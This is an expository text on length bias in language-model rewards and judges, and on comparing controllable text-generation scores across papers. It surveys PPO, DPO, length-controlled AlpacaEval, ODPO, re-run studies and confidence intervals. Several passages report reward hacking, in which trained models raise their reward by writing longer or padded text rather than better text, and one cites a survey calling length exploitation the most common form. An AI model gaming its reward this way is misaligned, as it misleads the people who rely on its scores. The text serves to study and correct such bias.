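In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues rewarded longer replies. The reward for a reply of T tokens was ln(T/1024), so growing from 50 to 100 tokens raised the reward as much as growing from 500 to 1,000. They chose length to have a measure "free of reward overoptimization and noise", but length fits that description only because they defined longer replies as better.

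The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate scorer to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply. In its blockwise form, the language model writes K candidates for the next block of text, the scorer selects the one with the highest predicted reward, and the process repeats. With K = 6, this reached about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the longest of 50 complete replies.

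The similar KL values fit the formula for best-of-n sampling given earlier. Each choice among six blocks adds at most 0.96 nats, so three choices add at most about 2.9 nats, which is also the limit for one choice among 50 replies.

This experiment isolates how efficiently a method searches for high-reward text. Mudgal and colleagues could also compare a scorer's predictions with the actual lengths. Another way of training the scorer gave much noisier predictions, which they suspect is why it did badly in the blockwise test.

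Length can also be a practical goal, because long chains of reasoning cost money. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes training on preference pairs that favour the shorter answer whether or not it is correct, so the data can be built without an answer key.

Mudgal and colleagues also steered replies towards being helpful and harmless, and the replies grew longer, although this was not a goal. When they added a length penalty, the replies stayed at their original length but won fewer comparisons against the unsteered model's replies, as judged by the language model PaLM 2-L. The shorter replies may have lost useful detail, or PaLM 2-L may have rated long replies higher just for their length.

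### How much of the reward gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in preference training. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three datasets, using reward models learned from people's choices, votes on a technical forum and synthetic comparisons. They then grouped the outputs into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

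Suppose 100-token answers earn a reward of 1 and 200-token answers earn 2, both before and after training. If the share of 200-token answers rises from 10% to 90%, the average reward rises from 1.1 to 1.9. The reward at each length is unchanged, so the shift to longer answers accounts for the whole increase.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
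|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 27% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% |

The 2% figure is the least certain because few WebGPT answers had similar lengths before and after training, which left little to compare. With a stronger penalty on drift, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. On Stack, answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

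Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with 1 − |T/L − 1|, where T is the number of tokens and L is a target. With their WebGPT target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the results with the starting model's answers:

| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward | Win rate, longest of 8 answers |
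|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |

A reward that ignored the content thus did about as well as one learned from preferences. A simple preference for long answers doesn't explain the WebGPT results, where the model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but won more often than the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141.

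Training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift kept the model from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

They traced the bias mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward's correlation with length was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length brought it down to −0.13, but the reward model then learned very little from the data. It scored the preferred answer higher only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and close to guessing.

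### Length-regularised DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so it was unclear whether it would have the same problem. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that it did. In the paper's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens, 5% longer than the rejected ones at 75.7. DPO models trained on such data wrote answers about twice as long as either kind.

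Their remedy subtracts α times the answer's length from the reward in DPO's objective. The same derivation as before then adds one term to DPO's loss. If m is the difference inside the original loss, and |w| and |l| are the lengths of the better and worse texts, the new loss is

−ln σ( m + α(|w| − |l|) )

The extra term attributes part of each preference to length, so the model learns less from pairs in which the longer text won. With α = 0.01, a better text that is 100 tokens longer starts with a predicted 73% chance of winning instead of 50%. The pair's effect on the weights depends on the predicted chance that the better text loses, which falls from 50% to 27%. If the better text is 100 tokens shorter, that chance rises to 73%.

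At similar average lengths, the regularised models had win rates up to about 20% higher than standard DPO on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries, as judged by GPT-4. To match the lengths, Park and colleagues compared regularised models with a low β to standard ones with a high β, so the regularised models had also drifted further from the reference model. At the same β, regularisation made the text much shorter than standard DPO did, with no significant change in win rate, which is a fairly good result given that GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers.

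They also found why a 5% difference in the data could double the length of the output. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the human-labelled pairs, so a length check on the original preference data would have missed the problem. But on text that the trained models wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance.

### What has held up since

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. But length bias is no longer always in the same direction.

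*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models would choose a correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. In some pairs the correct solution was concise, and in others it was verbose.

| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
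| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model did much better when the correct answer was long. The three newer ones in the table did better when it was short, so they may have learned to penalise padding a little too much. A correction for length bias raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. A researcher who assumed that every reward model favours long text could adjust such a model's scores in the wrong direction.

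Findings on language-model judges conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, with the caveat that it used only one scoring rubric and one way of measuring differences in length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested for the bias more directly by comparing answers with padded versions, which add length without substance, and with truncated versions, which are shorter and less complete.

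Three of its five judges favoured the padded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded answers (−0.12), and it chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time. The padding test is better evidence about length itself, because length and content vary together in ordinary pairs of answers. Since judges differ this much, researchers need to run this kind of test on the judge they plan to use.

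The main conclusion of the 2023 work, that a rising reward can come largely from a change in length, still stands. The shares of 2%, 27% and 53% describe particular 7-billion-parameter models and reward models from that year, so they are not reliable estimates for current systems.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. A language model judges each pair, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. Asking the tested model for more or less detail could change its win rate a lot. With GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers as the baseline, the same model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

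Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins on instruction x) = σ( a + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + b · γ_x )

Here a is the tested model's overall strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the regression's weight on length for this model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and b is how strongly the model's results depend on that difficulty.

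To get the length-controlled win rate, they set Δ to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

100 × average of σ( a + b · γ_x )

Suppose φ is 1 and a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so a and b are zero. If its answers are always one standard deviation longer, its ordinary win rate is σ(0.76), or 68%, while its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The length correction changed the order of the leaderboard. Before the correction, a Mistral model whose developers used a reward model to select the best of 16 answers led Claude 3 Opus 34.9% to 29.0%. The Mistral model's answers were almost twice as long, and after the correction it trailed 30.0% to 40.4%.

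Dubois and colleagues compared the new ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Over 38 models, the Spearman rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, so the evidence that the correction brings the ranking closer to people's is good but not conclusive. Both correlations compare rankings of whole systems, so they give little evidence of whether the judge is right about a single pair of answers.

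The correction also made the benchmark harder to manipulate, but manipulation was still possible. The range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates shrank to 41.9–51.6%, but Claude 2.1 still went from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the detailed one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length.

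Correcting for length can also create a new way to inflate scores. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, although the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. Limiting the size of φ, the length coefficient, reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%.

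### When length carries information

Correcting scores for length can remove credit for useful detail as well as for padding. An answer that gives all five steps for resetting a router is longer and better than one that leaves out two, but a regression may attribute its advantage to length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

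Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption. They defend it by pointing to the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena. Voters there also want complete answers, so a correction that mostly removed useful content should have lowered that correlation. This is a reasonable defence for the leaderboard as a whole, but it doesn't show that the correction is fair to any particular model. Voters may also like length for its own sake. In the MT-Bench votes discussed earlier, simple features such as length and punctuation predicted about two-thirds of people's choices.

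It is often better to set the length before the model writes an answer. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the right length is unclear for many requests, and that stating it in the instruction removes the ambiguity. The model then has to use a fixed amount of space well. AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, instead compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. With both methods, the judge can reward information without guessing what a longer or shorter answer would have contained.

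For a product whose users choose how much to read, the ordinary win rate may be the right measure, as long as the judge doesn't reward padding. The length-controlled rate is more useful for telling whether training has improved a model's answers or only made them longer. Reporting both rates, along with the average length, takes little extra work.

### Length and sentiment scores

Length can distort a sentiment score in two ways. The first is truncation. Classifiers built on DistilBERT or RoBERTa, including SiEBERT, accept at most 512 tokens, and evaluation code commonly discards the rest. If a 700-token review gives its verdict in the last 100 tokens, the classifier scores it without the verdict, as with the cut-off war-film review described earlier. A generated review that praises a film for 512 tokens and then condemns it gets a high score.

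If the researcher scores the prompt together with the output, the prompt uses up part of the classifier's input limit. The classifier also has its own tokenizer, so a text that was 500 tokens long for the language model may be too long for the classifier. These problems don't affect continuations of 24 or 48 tokens, but current models often write much more. A researcher can split long texts into sections and score each one, but should first check on some hand-labelled texts whether the average score or the final section's score agrees better with readers' judgments. The researcher should also report how many texts exceeded the limit.

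Length also distorts scores in a second way, by changing how much evidence the classifier has. Suppose two systems write texts in which each sentence independently has a 70% chance of being positive, and a classifier labels each text by the majority of its sentences.

| Sentences per text | Share of texts labelled positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 15 | 95% |

A system that writes 15 sentences would score 11 points higher than one that writes five, although both control the tone of each sentence equally well. If fewer than half of the sentences were positive, extra length would lower the score instead. Real classifiers don't count sentences, and real sentences aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, an effect of length is consistent with SiEBERT's lower accuracy on review titles than on full reviews.

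The higher score may be accurate, since readers may also find the longer text more clearly positive. But it would be wrong to credit the steering method with an advantage that came from the extra length. Similarly, a model that can choose its own length during training may raise a sentiment reward by adding more mild praise. Total KL divergence also tends to grow with length, so longer outputs can change the model's position on both axes of a reward–KL plot.

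The simplest way to keep length from distorting scores is to have every system write the same number of tokens, as the early sentiment experiments did. This can cut texts off before the overall opinion is stated, so for longer reviews it may be better to request a length and allow some tolerance. If the outputs already exist, the researcher can compare control scores within length bands, as Singhal and colleagues did with rewards.

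A regression like the one for AlpacaEval would also work, with the classifier's label as the outcome and the system and length as predictors. Both methods need texts of similar length from both systems. If one system always writes 50 words and the other always writes 300, no adjustment can separate the effect of length from the effect of the system, and the researcher has to generate new texts.

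## Comparing scores from different papers

Lorandi and Belz's comparison of controlled generators opens with three papers that all report a sentiment control score:

| Paper | Prompts | Classifier | Classifier's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues (GeDi) | Books | RoBERTa | SST-2 |
| Yu and colleagues (Attribute Alignment) | PPLM's short prompts | BERT | IMDb |
| Zhang and Song (DisCup) | Web pages | DistilBERT | SST-2 |

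These papers all use different prompts and different classifiers, so their scores can't show which method works best. To find out, Lorandi and Belz reran a set of published systems under the same conditions.

### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, an online library of language-technology papers, in September 2023 and found 110 papers that proposed a new model or control method. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten had public code and trained models. They dropped two systems whose topics didn't match the others', then added two widely used systems from outside the Anthology and two general language models, Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B, for a total of 12.

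The prompts came from four datasets: 35 PPLM prompts, 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 story openings and 625 captions. For sentiment, each system wrote about 43,000 texts, with one positive and one negative text for every prompt under each of three random seeds. The systems kept the settings from their original papers. Three classifiers scored every text, and the control score is the average of their results.

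Overall scores weight each dataset by its size, so the web openings make up 69% of the total and the PPLM prompts only 0.5%. A system that did well on stories but badly on web text would get a low overall score.

These are the results for six of the nine systems in the sentiment test, with the two language models given only a written request:

| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average | Majority vote |
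|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| DisCup | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| GeDi | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% | 97.4% |
| LLaMa2 70B | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Falcon 40B | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| PPLM | 74.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

GeDi scores 2 points higher than Prior CTG under DistilBERT and 5 points higher under T5, but 11 points lower under DeBERTa. If a paper used only one of these classifiers, the choice of classifier would determine which system ranked higher.

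The rest of the ranking is much more stable. All three classifiers rank the same four systems highest, followed by Falcon, PPLM, BOLT, CAT-PAW and DExperts in that order. The results therefore support a four-way tie for first place and a clear order below it, at least for these versions of the systems.

### What an average of classifiers hides

GeDi and LLaMa2 have almost the same average score, 91.2% and 90.7%, but GeDi's majority-vote score is 8 points higher because the classifiers' rejections overlap less on its texts. The three classifiers make about 26 rejections per 100 GeDi texts, but two or more of them reject the same text in only about 3 cases. Around 20 texts are therefore rejected by only one classifier, nearly always DeBERTa. For LLaMa2, the classifiers make about 28 rejections per 100 texts, and two or more of them reject 11 of the texts, so at most 6 are rejected by only one.

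LLaMa2's score reflects failures that several classifiers agree on, while GeDi's depends on whether DeBERTa is right. DeBERTa may be wrong here, since it misses many positive reviews on Yelp and GeDi scored worse on positive requests than on negative ones. The classifier also comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, which may have raised that system's score.

On the other hand, DistilBERT and T5 were both trained on SST-2 and may wrongly accept the same texts. GeDi's true rate could be near 97%, near 81% or somewhere between, and averaging the classifiers' scores can't settle which. The study had no human ratings, a limitation that Lorandi and Belz acknowledge. People could mostly answer the question by reading 100 of the GeDi texts that only DeBERTa rejected.

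The average and the majority vote have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 across the systems, even though a different system comes first under each. The scores range from 50% to 97%, so a change of order among the top systems hardly affects the correlation.

### Where the conditions still differed

Output length was limited to 20 tokens for DisCup and DExperts, 50 for Prior CTG and PPLM, and 100 for GeDi and the two language models. Longer texts can give a classifier more evidence, so some of the gaps between the systems' scores may come from length.

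Some of the examples given to the language models were also poor. LLaMa2's average fell from 90.7% with a written request alone to 82.1% with two examples, and Falcon's fell from 79.8% to 65.8%. Lorandi and Belz conclude that examples do not help with the task. But for the PPLM prompts and web openings, the "positive" and "negative" examples were both neutral sentences, the first about the geology of the Moon and the second about a spacecraft's sail, which could easily mislead a model about what to write.

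Their broader conclusion, that specialised methods consistently outperform general language models, is too strong for sentiment. Given only a written request, LLaMa2 scored within 2 points of the best average and well ahead of PPLM, BOLT, CAT-PAW and DExperts. Both general models date from 2023, so their results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The topic test was even less equal. Most systems wrote about world news, sports, business, and science and technology. PPLM and CAT-PAW had no usable setting for the first three, so their scores apparently cover only science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system. PPLM came third with 72% and CAT-PAW fourth with 62%, but neither figure can be compared with LLaMa2's 56% across all four topics.

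For keywords, the result depended on what counted as success:

| System | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% |
| LLaMa2 70B | 89.8% | 27.6% |
| Falcon 40B | 63.6% | 28.8% |

LLaMa2 leads Falcon by 26 points under the lenient rule and trails by 1 under the strict one. If two papers report "keyword coverage", a reader has to find out which rule each used before comparing their scores. BOLT took almost five minutes per text, so it ran only on the 35 PPLM prompts in this test, and its scores cover a narrower set of prompts than the other methods' scores.

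### Two attributes at once

Some tests require two attributes together, such as a negative text about sports. Papers usually report the average of the two control scores, which can be high even if few texts have both attributes. If half of a system's texts have only the right sentiment and the other half have only the right topic, the average is 50% even though no text has both.

Lorandi and Belz therefore also report how often both attributes are right in the same text:

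| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| LLaMa2 70B | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The averages are 21 to 25 points higher than the joint rates. The systems rank in the same order on both measures here, but the order can differ. If success on one attribute is independent of success on the other, a system that scores 90% and 60% averages 75% and gets both right 54% of the time. A system that scores 74% on each has a lower average but gets both right slightly more often, 55% of the time.

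In this study, the product of the two separate rates is within 2 points of the measured joint rate for every system in the table. For Prior CTG, 85.5% of 64.9% is 55.5%, and the measured joint rate is 53.9%. When a paper gives only the separate scores, a reader can use their product as a rough estimate of the joint rate. This estimate assumes that the two scores are independent. Without that assumption, the joint rate must be at least the sum of the two scores minus 100% and at most the lower score, which for Prior CTG gives a range of 50.4% to 64.9%.

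According to the study's text, PPLM is the best system on both measures, but in its table Prior CTG is 2 points ahead on each. PPLM may again have covered only one topic, which also makes its rank doubtful.

### Original scores against re-run scores

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their own scores with the original papers' scores on the same prompts. Two of the systems were tested on both sentiment and topic, which gives eight pairs:

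| System | Attribute | Original | Re-run | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% | −8.1 |
| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% | +13.2 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% | −15.2 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% | +3.4 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% | −44.9 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% | −2.1 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8% | 89.7% | −8.1 |
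| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1% | 76.5% | +27.4 |

The correlation between the original and re-run scores is only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz take the discrepancies as a sign that published claims "may substantially misrepresent true system capabilities", but the result depends heavily on DExperts.

A score of 50.5% is about chance level, because half the requests are for positive text and half for negative. A method that worked in its original paper might score somewhat lower under new classifiers, but losing all control over sentiment on the same kind of prompt would be surprising.

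A likely cause is the DExperts parameter alpha, which the study's settings list as zero. In the method's usual formula, alpha weights the difference between the expert and anti-expert models. If it has the same meaning here, the steering was switched off and the test measured ordinary GPT-2.

Multi CTG's scores in the two-attribute test look suspicious for the same reason. With two sentiments and four topics, a system unaffected by its instructions would score 50% on sentiment, 25% on topic and 12.5% on both together. Multi CTG scored 50.1%, 24.9% and 12.5%. Only 6.3% of its word pairs were distinct, so it may have produced much the same text for every request. Both cases look more like failed re-runs than evidence against the original papers.

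Across all eight pairs, the correlation between the original and re-run scores is 0.31, and the re-run scores are on average 4.3 points lower. Without DExperts, the correlation over the other seven pairs is 0.74, and the re-run scores are on average 1.5 points higher. Eight pairs are also too few for a precise estimate, since a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

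Some of the other changes may have ordinary explanations. Six of the eight pairs use the 35 PPLM prompts, which give at most 210 texts per system for sentiment. PPLM's rise of 3.4 points is within the margin of error of about 5 points. CAT-PAW's large gains may arise because its developers, Gu and colleagues, often averaged its scores over every steering strength, including very weak ones, which would give a lower score than a single good setting. Prior CTG's fall from 99.7% may be partly due to mistakes by the three classifiers, which are right on only about 90% of Yelp reviews.

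The comparison shows that a published score poorly predicts what a system will score elsewhere. Even without DExperts, five of the seven scores rose or fell by more than 8 points. But the evidence that papers generally exaggerate their scores is weak.

### Variants of the film-review test

Papers on alignment methods often repeat the film-review test from the DPO paper, and they usually plot reward against KL divergence with DPO as a baseline. The details differ between papers here too, so the results are less comparable than they look.

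Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) say in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that they follow Rafailov and colleagues. DPO treats all preference pairs alike, whether one text is slightly or far better than the other. ODPO, the method Amini and colleagues propose, requires a larger margin between the two texts when their rewards differ more.

| | DPO paper | ODPO paper |
|---|---|---|
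| Base model | gpt2-large | gpt2-large |
| Prompts | First 2 to 8 tokens of a review | Opening of a review |
| Completions per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Training pairs | 150,000 | 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 |
| Classifier | SiEBERT | distilbert-imdb |
| Reward used to form pairs | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "positive", plus 1 if the label is positive |
| Reward on the plot | Classifier's average reward | Average probability of "positive" |
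| KL | Total over a completion | Divergence between distributions over whole responses |
| Points on the plot | Checkpoints every 100 steps | The fine-tuned model at each β, sampled with two random seeds |

The plots from these two papers are not comparable, even for DPO itself, because Rafailov and colleagues trained it on 15 to 30 times as many pairs as Amini and colleagues did. The amount of data can make a large difference. Amini and colleagues report that KL was about ten times as high with 10,000 pairs as with 7,500.

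The starting model also affects the comparison. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on film reviews until convergence, while the DPO paper gives two different accounts of how long its starting model was trained. If one reference model writes positive reviews 50% of the time and another 60%, raising the share to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats from the first and 0.23 from the second. A method tested on the second model would therefore look more efficient even if it were no better.

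### When the reward scale matters

Amini and colleagues' training reward adds 1 to the probability for texts labelled positive, so they get rewards from 1.5 to 2, while texts labelled negative get rewards from 0 to 0.5. The extra 1 keeps the texts in the same order as their probabilities, so it has no effect on DPO, which uses only the order of the two texts.

It does affect ODPO, which replaces DPO's loss, −ln σ(m), with

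−ln σ( m − ln d )

Here m is the difference inside DPO's original loss and d is the difference between the two texts' rewards. At the start of training, m is zero and a pair's influence on the model is proportional to d/(1 + d). In DPO, the corresponding figure is 1/2 for every pair.

| Probabilities of "positive" | d with the extra 1 | Influence | d without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
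| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The extra 1 gives a pair with one positive and one negative text more influence than it has under DPO, while plain probabilities would give it slightly less. Someone who repeated the experiment with a "probability reward" would therefore train a different version of ODPO.

The scale also matters if someone plots the training reward. Suppose 90 of 100 texts have a 0.98 probability of being positive and the other ten have 0.02. Across all 100, the average probability is 0.88, but the average training reward is 1.78. Amini and colleagues avoid this confusion by plotting probabilities.

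### DPO as a common baseline

The five alignment papers discussed so far that report DPO results on film reviews give it quite different treatment:

| Paper | DPO runs in the comparison | Comparison supported |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 4 values of β, from 0.05 to 5 | DPO with PPO and simpler methods |
| Amini and colleagues | 14 values of β, from 0.1 to 5 | ODPO with DPO on up to 10,000 pairs |
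| Zeng and colleagues | β = 0.1 only | TDPO with DPO at one setting |
| Christopoulou and colleagues | 17 values of β, from 0.01 to 20 | SparsePO with DPO and both versions of TDPO |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | One published DPO model | Hidden-state alignment with that model |

Scores can be compared within each paper's own experiment. Christopoulou and colleagues' plot, described earlier, is the most useful for ranking methods from different papers, because it includes DPO and both versions of TDPO.

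Amini and colleagues summarise their plots by the share of Pareto-front points that belong to each method. A point is on the front if no other point has higher reward without higher KL, or lower KL without lower reward. ODPO's share was 100%, 66% and 100% with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. The share doesn't show how far ahead a method is, since a lead of 0.001 everywhere would also give 100%. It can also favour a method with noisier results, because lucky runs reach the front and unlucky ones don't lower its share.

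The result is better evidence for small datasets than for large ones. In the same paper's toxicity test, ODPO's share fell from 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs to 57% with 10,000. These figures are not enough to conclude that ODPO would beat DPO on the 150,000 pairs of the original test.

The horizontal axes may not match either. Zhang and colleagues plot KL per token, for example, while the DPO paper plots totals. Zeng and colleagues also plot sequential KL, their term for the sum of the forward KL at each token along a given text. They measured it separately on preferred and dispreferred texts, and found that under DPO it grew much faster on the dispreferred ones. Neither curve can go on a reward–KL plot that uses reverse KL measured on the trained model's own texts.

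Readers can catch some of these mismatches by using the minimum KL for a given reward, worked out earlier. If the reference model has an average reward of 0.5, the average reward at a total KL of 0.0166 nats can be at most about 0.59. A paper that reports a reward of 0.9 at that KL must be using a different unit or contain an error.

Two methods' leads over a baseline aren't comparable just because both papers use the same baseline. Suppose DPO's control score is 80% in one paper, where method A scores 90%, and 90% in another, where method B scores 95%. A's gain is twice as large in points, but both methods halve the number of failures. B also had less room to improve, and neither paper shows how its method would do under the other's conditions. Ranking ODPO against TDPO by their leads over DPO has the same problem.

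### How to make the comparison

1. **Check that the two scores measure the same thing.** The attribute, success rule, reward scale and KL definition all have to match. Some differences need only arithmetic. If a paper gives the total KL and number of tokens for each text, for example, a reader can work out either kind of per-token average. A score for one topic cannot be converted into a score for four.

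2. **Re-score released outputs.** If both teams have published their texts, running the same classifiers over both sets removes any difference in scoring and costs little. It doesn't remove differences in prompts or output length, so the comparison should use prompts that both sets share and texts of similar length. Lorandi and Belz have published the texts from all their systems, which means that anyone can add another classifier or collect human ratings.

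3. **Re-run the baselines.** A team that proposes a new method should run the older ones on its own prompts, with its own starting model where the methods allow it, and tune all of them with similar effort. This can be expensive. At the speeds Lorandi and Belz measured, writing their 43,000 sentiment texts one after another would take PPLM almost 19 days and Prior CTG about four hours. A smaller random sample of prompts is often enough, since 1,000 independent texts give a margin of error of at most about 3 points.

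4. **Test the re-run before using it.** The first step is to repeat the original experiment with its own prompts and classifier and see whether the score is close to the published one. The next is to run the model without steering. If the steered version scores no higher, or if the result is almost exactly at chance, the settings are probably wrong. Researchers should find the cause, or ask the original developers, before they report the score as the method's performance. Even unchanged code may give a different result later.

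5. **Compare rankings before values.** If two papers use different classifiers but both find that A beats B, the order is fairly credible even though the scores differ. The rankings should come from the same systems, and the leads should be larger than the noise. When classifiers disagree about the order, as they do for GeDi and Prior CTG, the ranking should show a tie until people have read the disputed texts.

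6. **Decline the comparison if neither re-scoring nor re-running is possible.** A table can still list both scores, with the prompts and classifier next to each, but it shouldn't rank them or print the higher one in bold. For the 34 systems in Lorandi and Belz's search that lacked public code or trained models, a reader who finds no released texts either has no better option.

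## Keeping scores reproducible when the scorer changes or is withdrawn

Repeating an evaluation seldom gives exactly the same scores, even with the original code, models and prompts. Some of the difference is due to chance, because the system being tested generates new texts each time. The scorer can also change between runs, or its provider can withdraw it.

### Re-running an evaluation with the original code

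In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz repeated the tests of two methods by Gu and colleagues, Prior CTG and Multi CTG. They downloaded the code and the trained models, then used each system to generate five continuations of each of the 35 PPLM prompts for each requested attribute. They scored the resulting 175 texts per attribute with the developers' own script. The table shows Prior CTG with and without an extension that also steers away from the opposite attribute.

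| Measure | Prior CTG, original | Re-run | With extension, original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Negative sentiment | 94.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Topic, average | 95.9% | 94.8% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Non-toxic | 90.7% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| Perplexity | 61.0 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 60.8 |

Nearly every score changed slightly, but the systems kept the same order in all 13 single-attribute comparisons and all 18 multi-attribute comparisons. These 31 results overlap, because averages are counted alongside the scores that make them up, but they are good evidence that the original rankings were sound.

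In the re-run with the developers' script, the extended Prior CTG scored 99.3% on sentiment overall, close to the published 99.7%. Lorandi and Belz measured only 91.6% on the same prompts in their 2026 comparison, so the gap probably comes from different classifiers or settings rather than from an exaggerated original score.

Lorandi and Belz summarise the gap between an original score and its repeat with CV\*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For two scores, CV\* is almost exactly their difference as a percentage of their mean. It averaged 1.2 for single attributes and 1.4 for several at once, and it is rarely below 5 for repeated human evaluations.

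CV\* makes differences between scores near 100% look small, though. Prior CTG's non-toxic share rose from 90.7% to 96.9%, which gives a CV\* of 6.6. If we count the toxic texts instead, their share fell from 9.3% to 3.1%, which gives a CV\* of about 100.

According to the original paper, the toxicity scores came from Google's Perspective API, but the released script used a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the Jigsaw comment data. Lorandi and Belz tried both and kept DeBERTa because its scores were closer to the published ones. Even so, all five results were 3.7 to 6.2 points higher than the originals. With the same scorer, chance would more likely have raised some and lowered others. Perhaps the published scores came from a version of Perspective that Google had since replaced, or from a different DeBERTa model.

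### How far a score moves by chance

If a share p of n independent texts pass, the standard error of that share is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 97% on 175 texts, this is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 2.5 points either way.

The formula breaks down near 100%. If all 175 texts pass, it gives an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval instead:

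( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 97.9% to 100% for 175 passes out of 175, and from 93.5% to 98.8% for 170 out of 175. In simulations with 100 test items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

Both formulas assume independent texts, but five continuations of one prompt are likely to succeed or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for this. When C prompts have equally many texts, it is close to

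√( Σ (p_c − p)² ) / C

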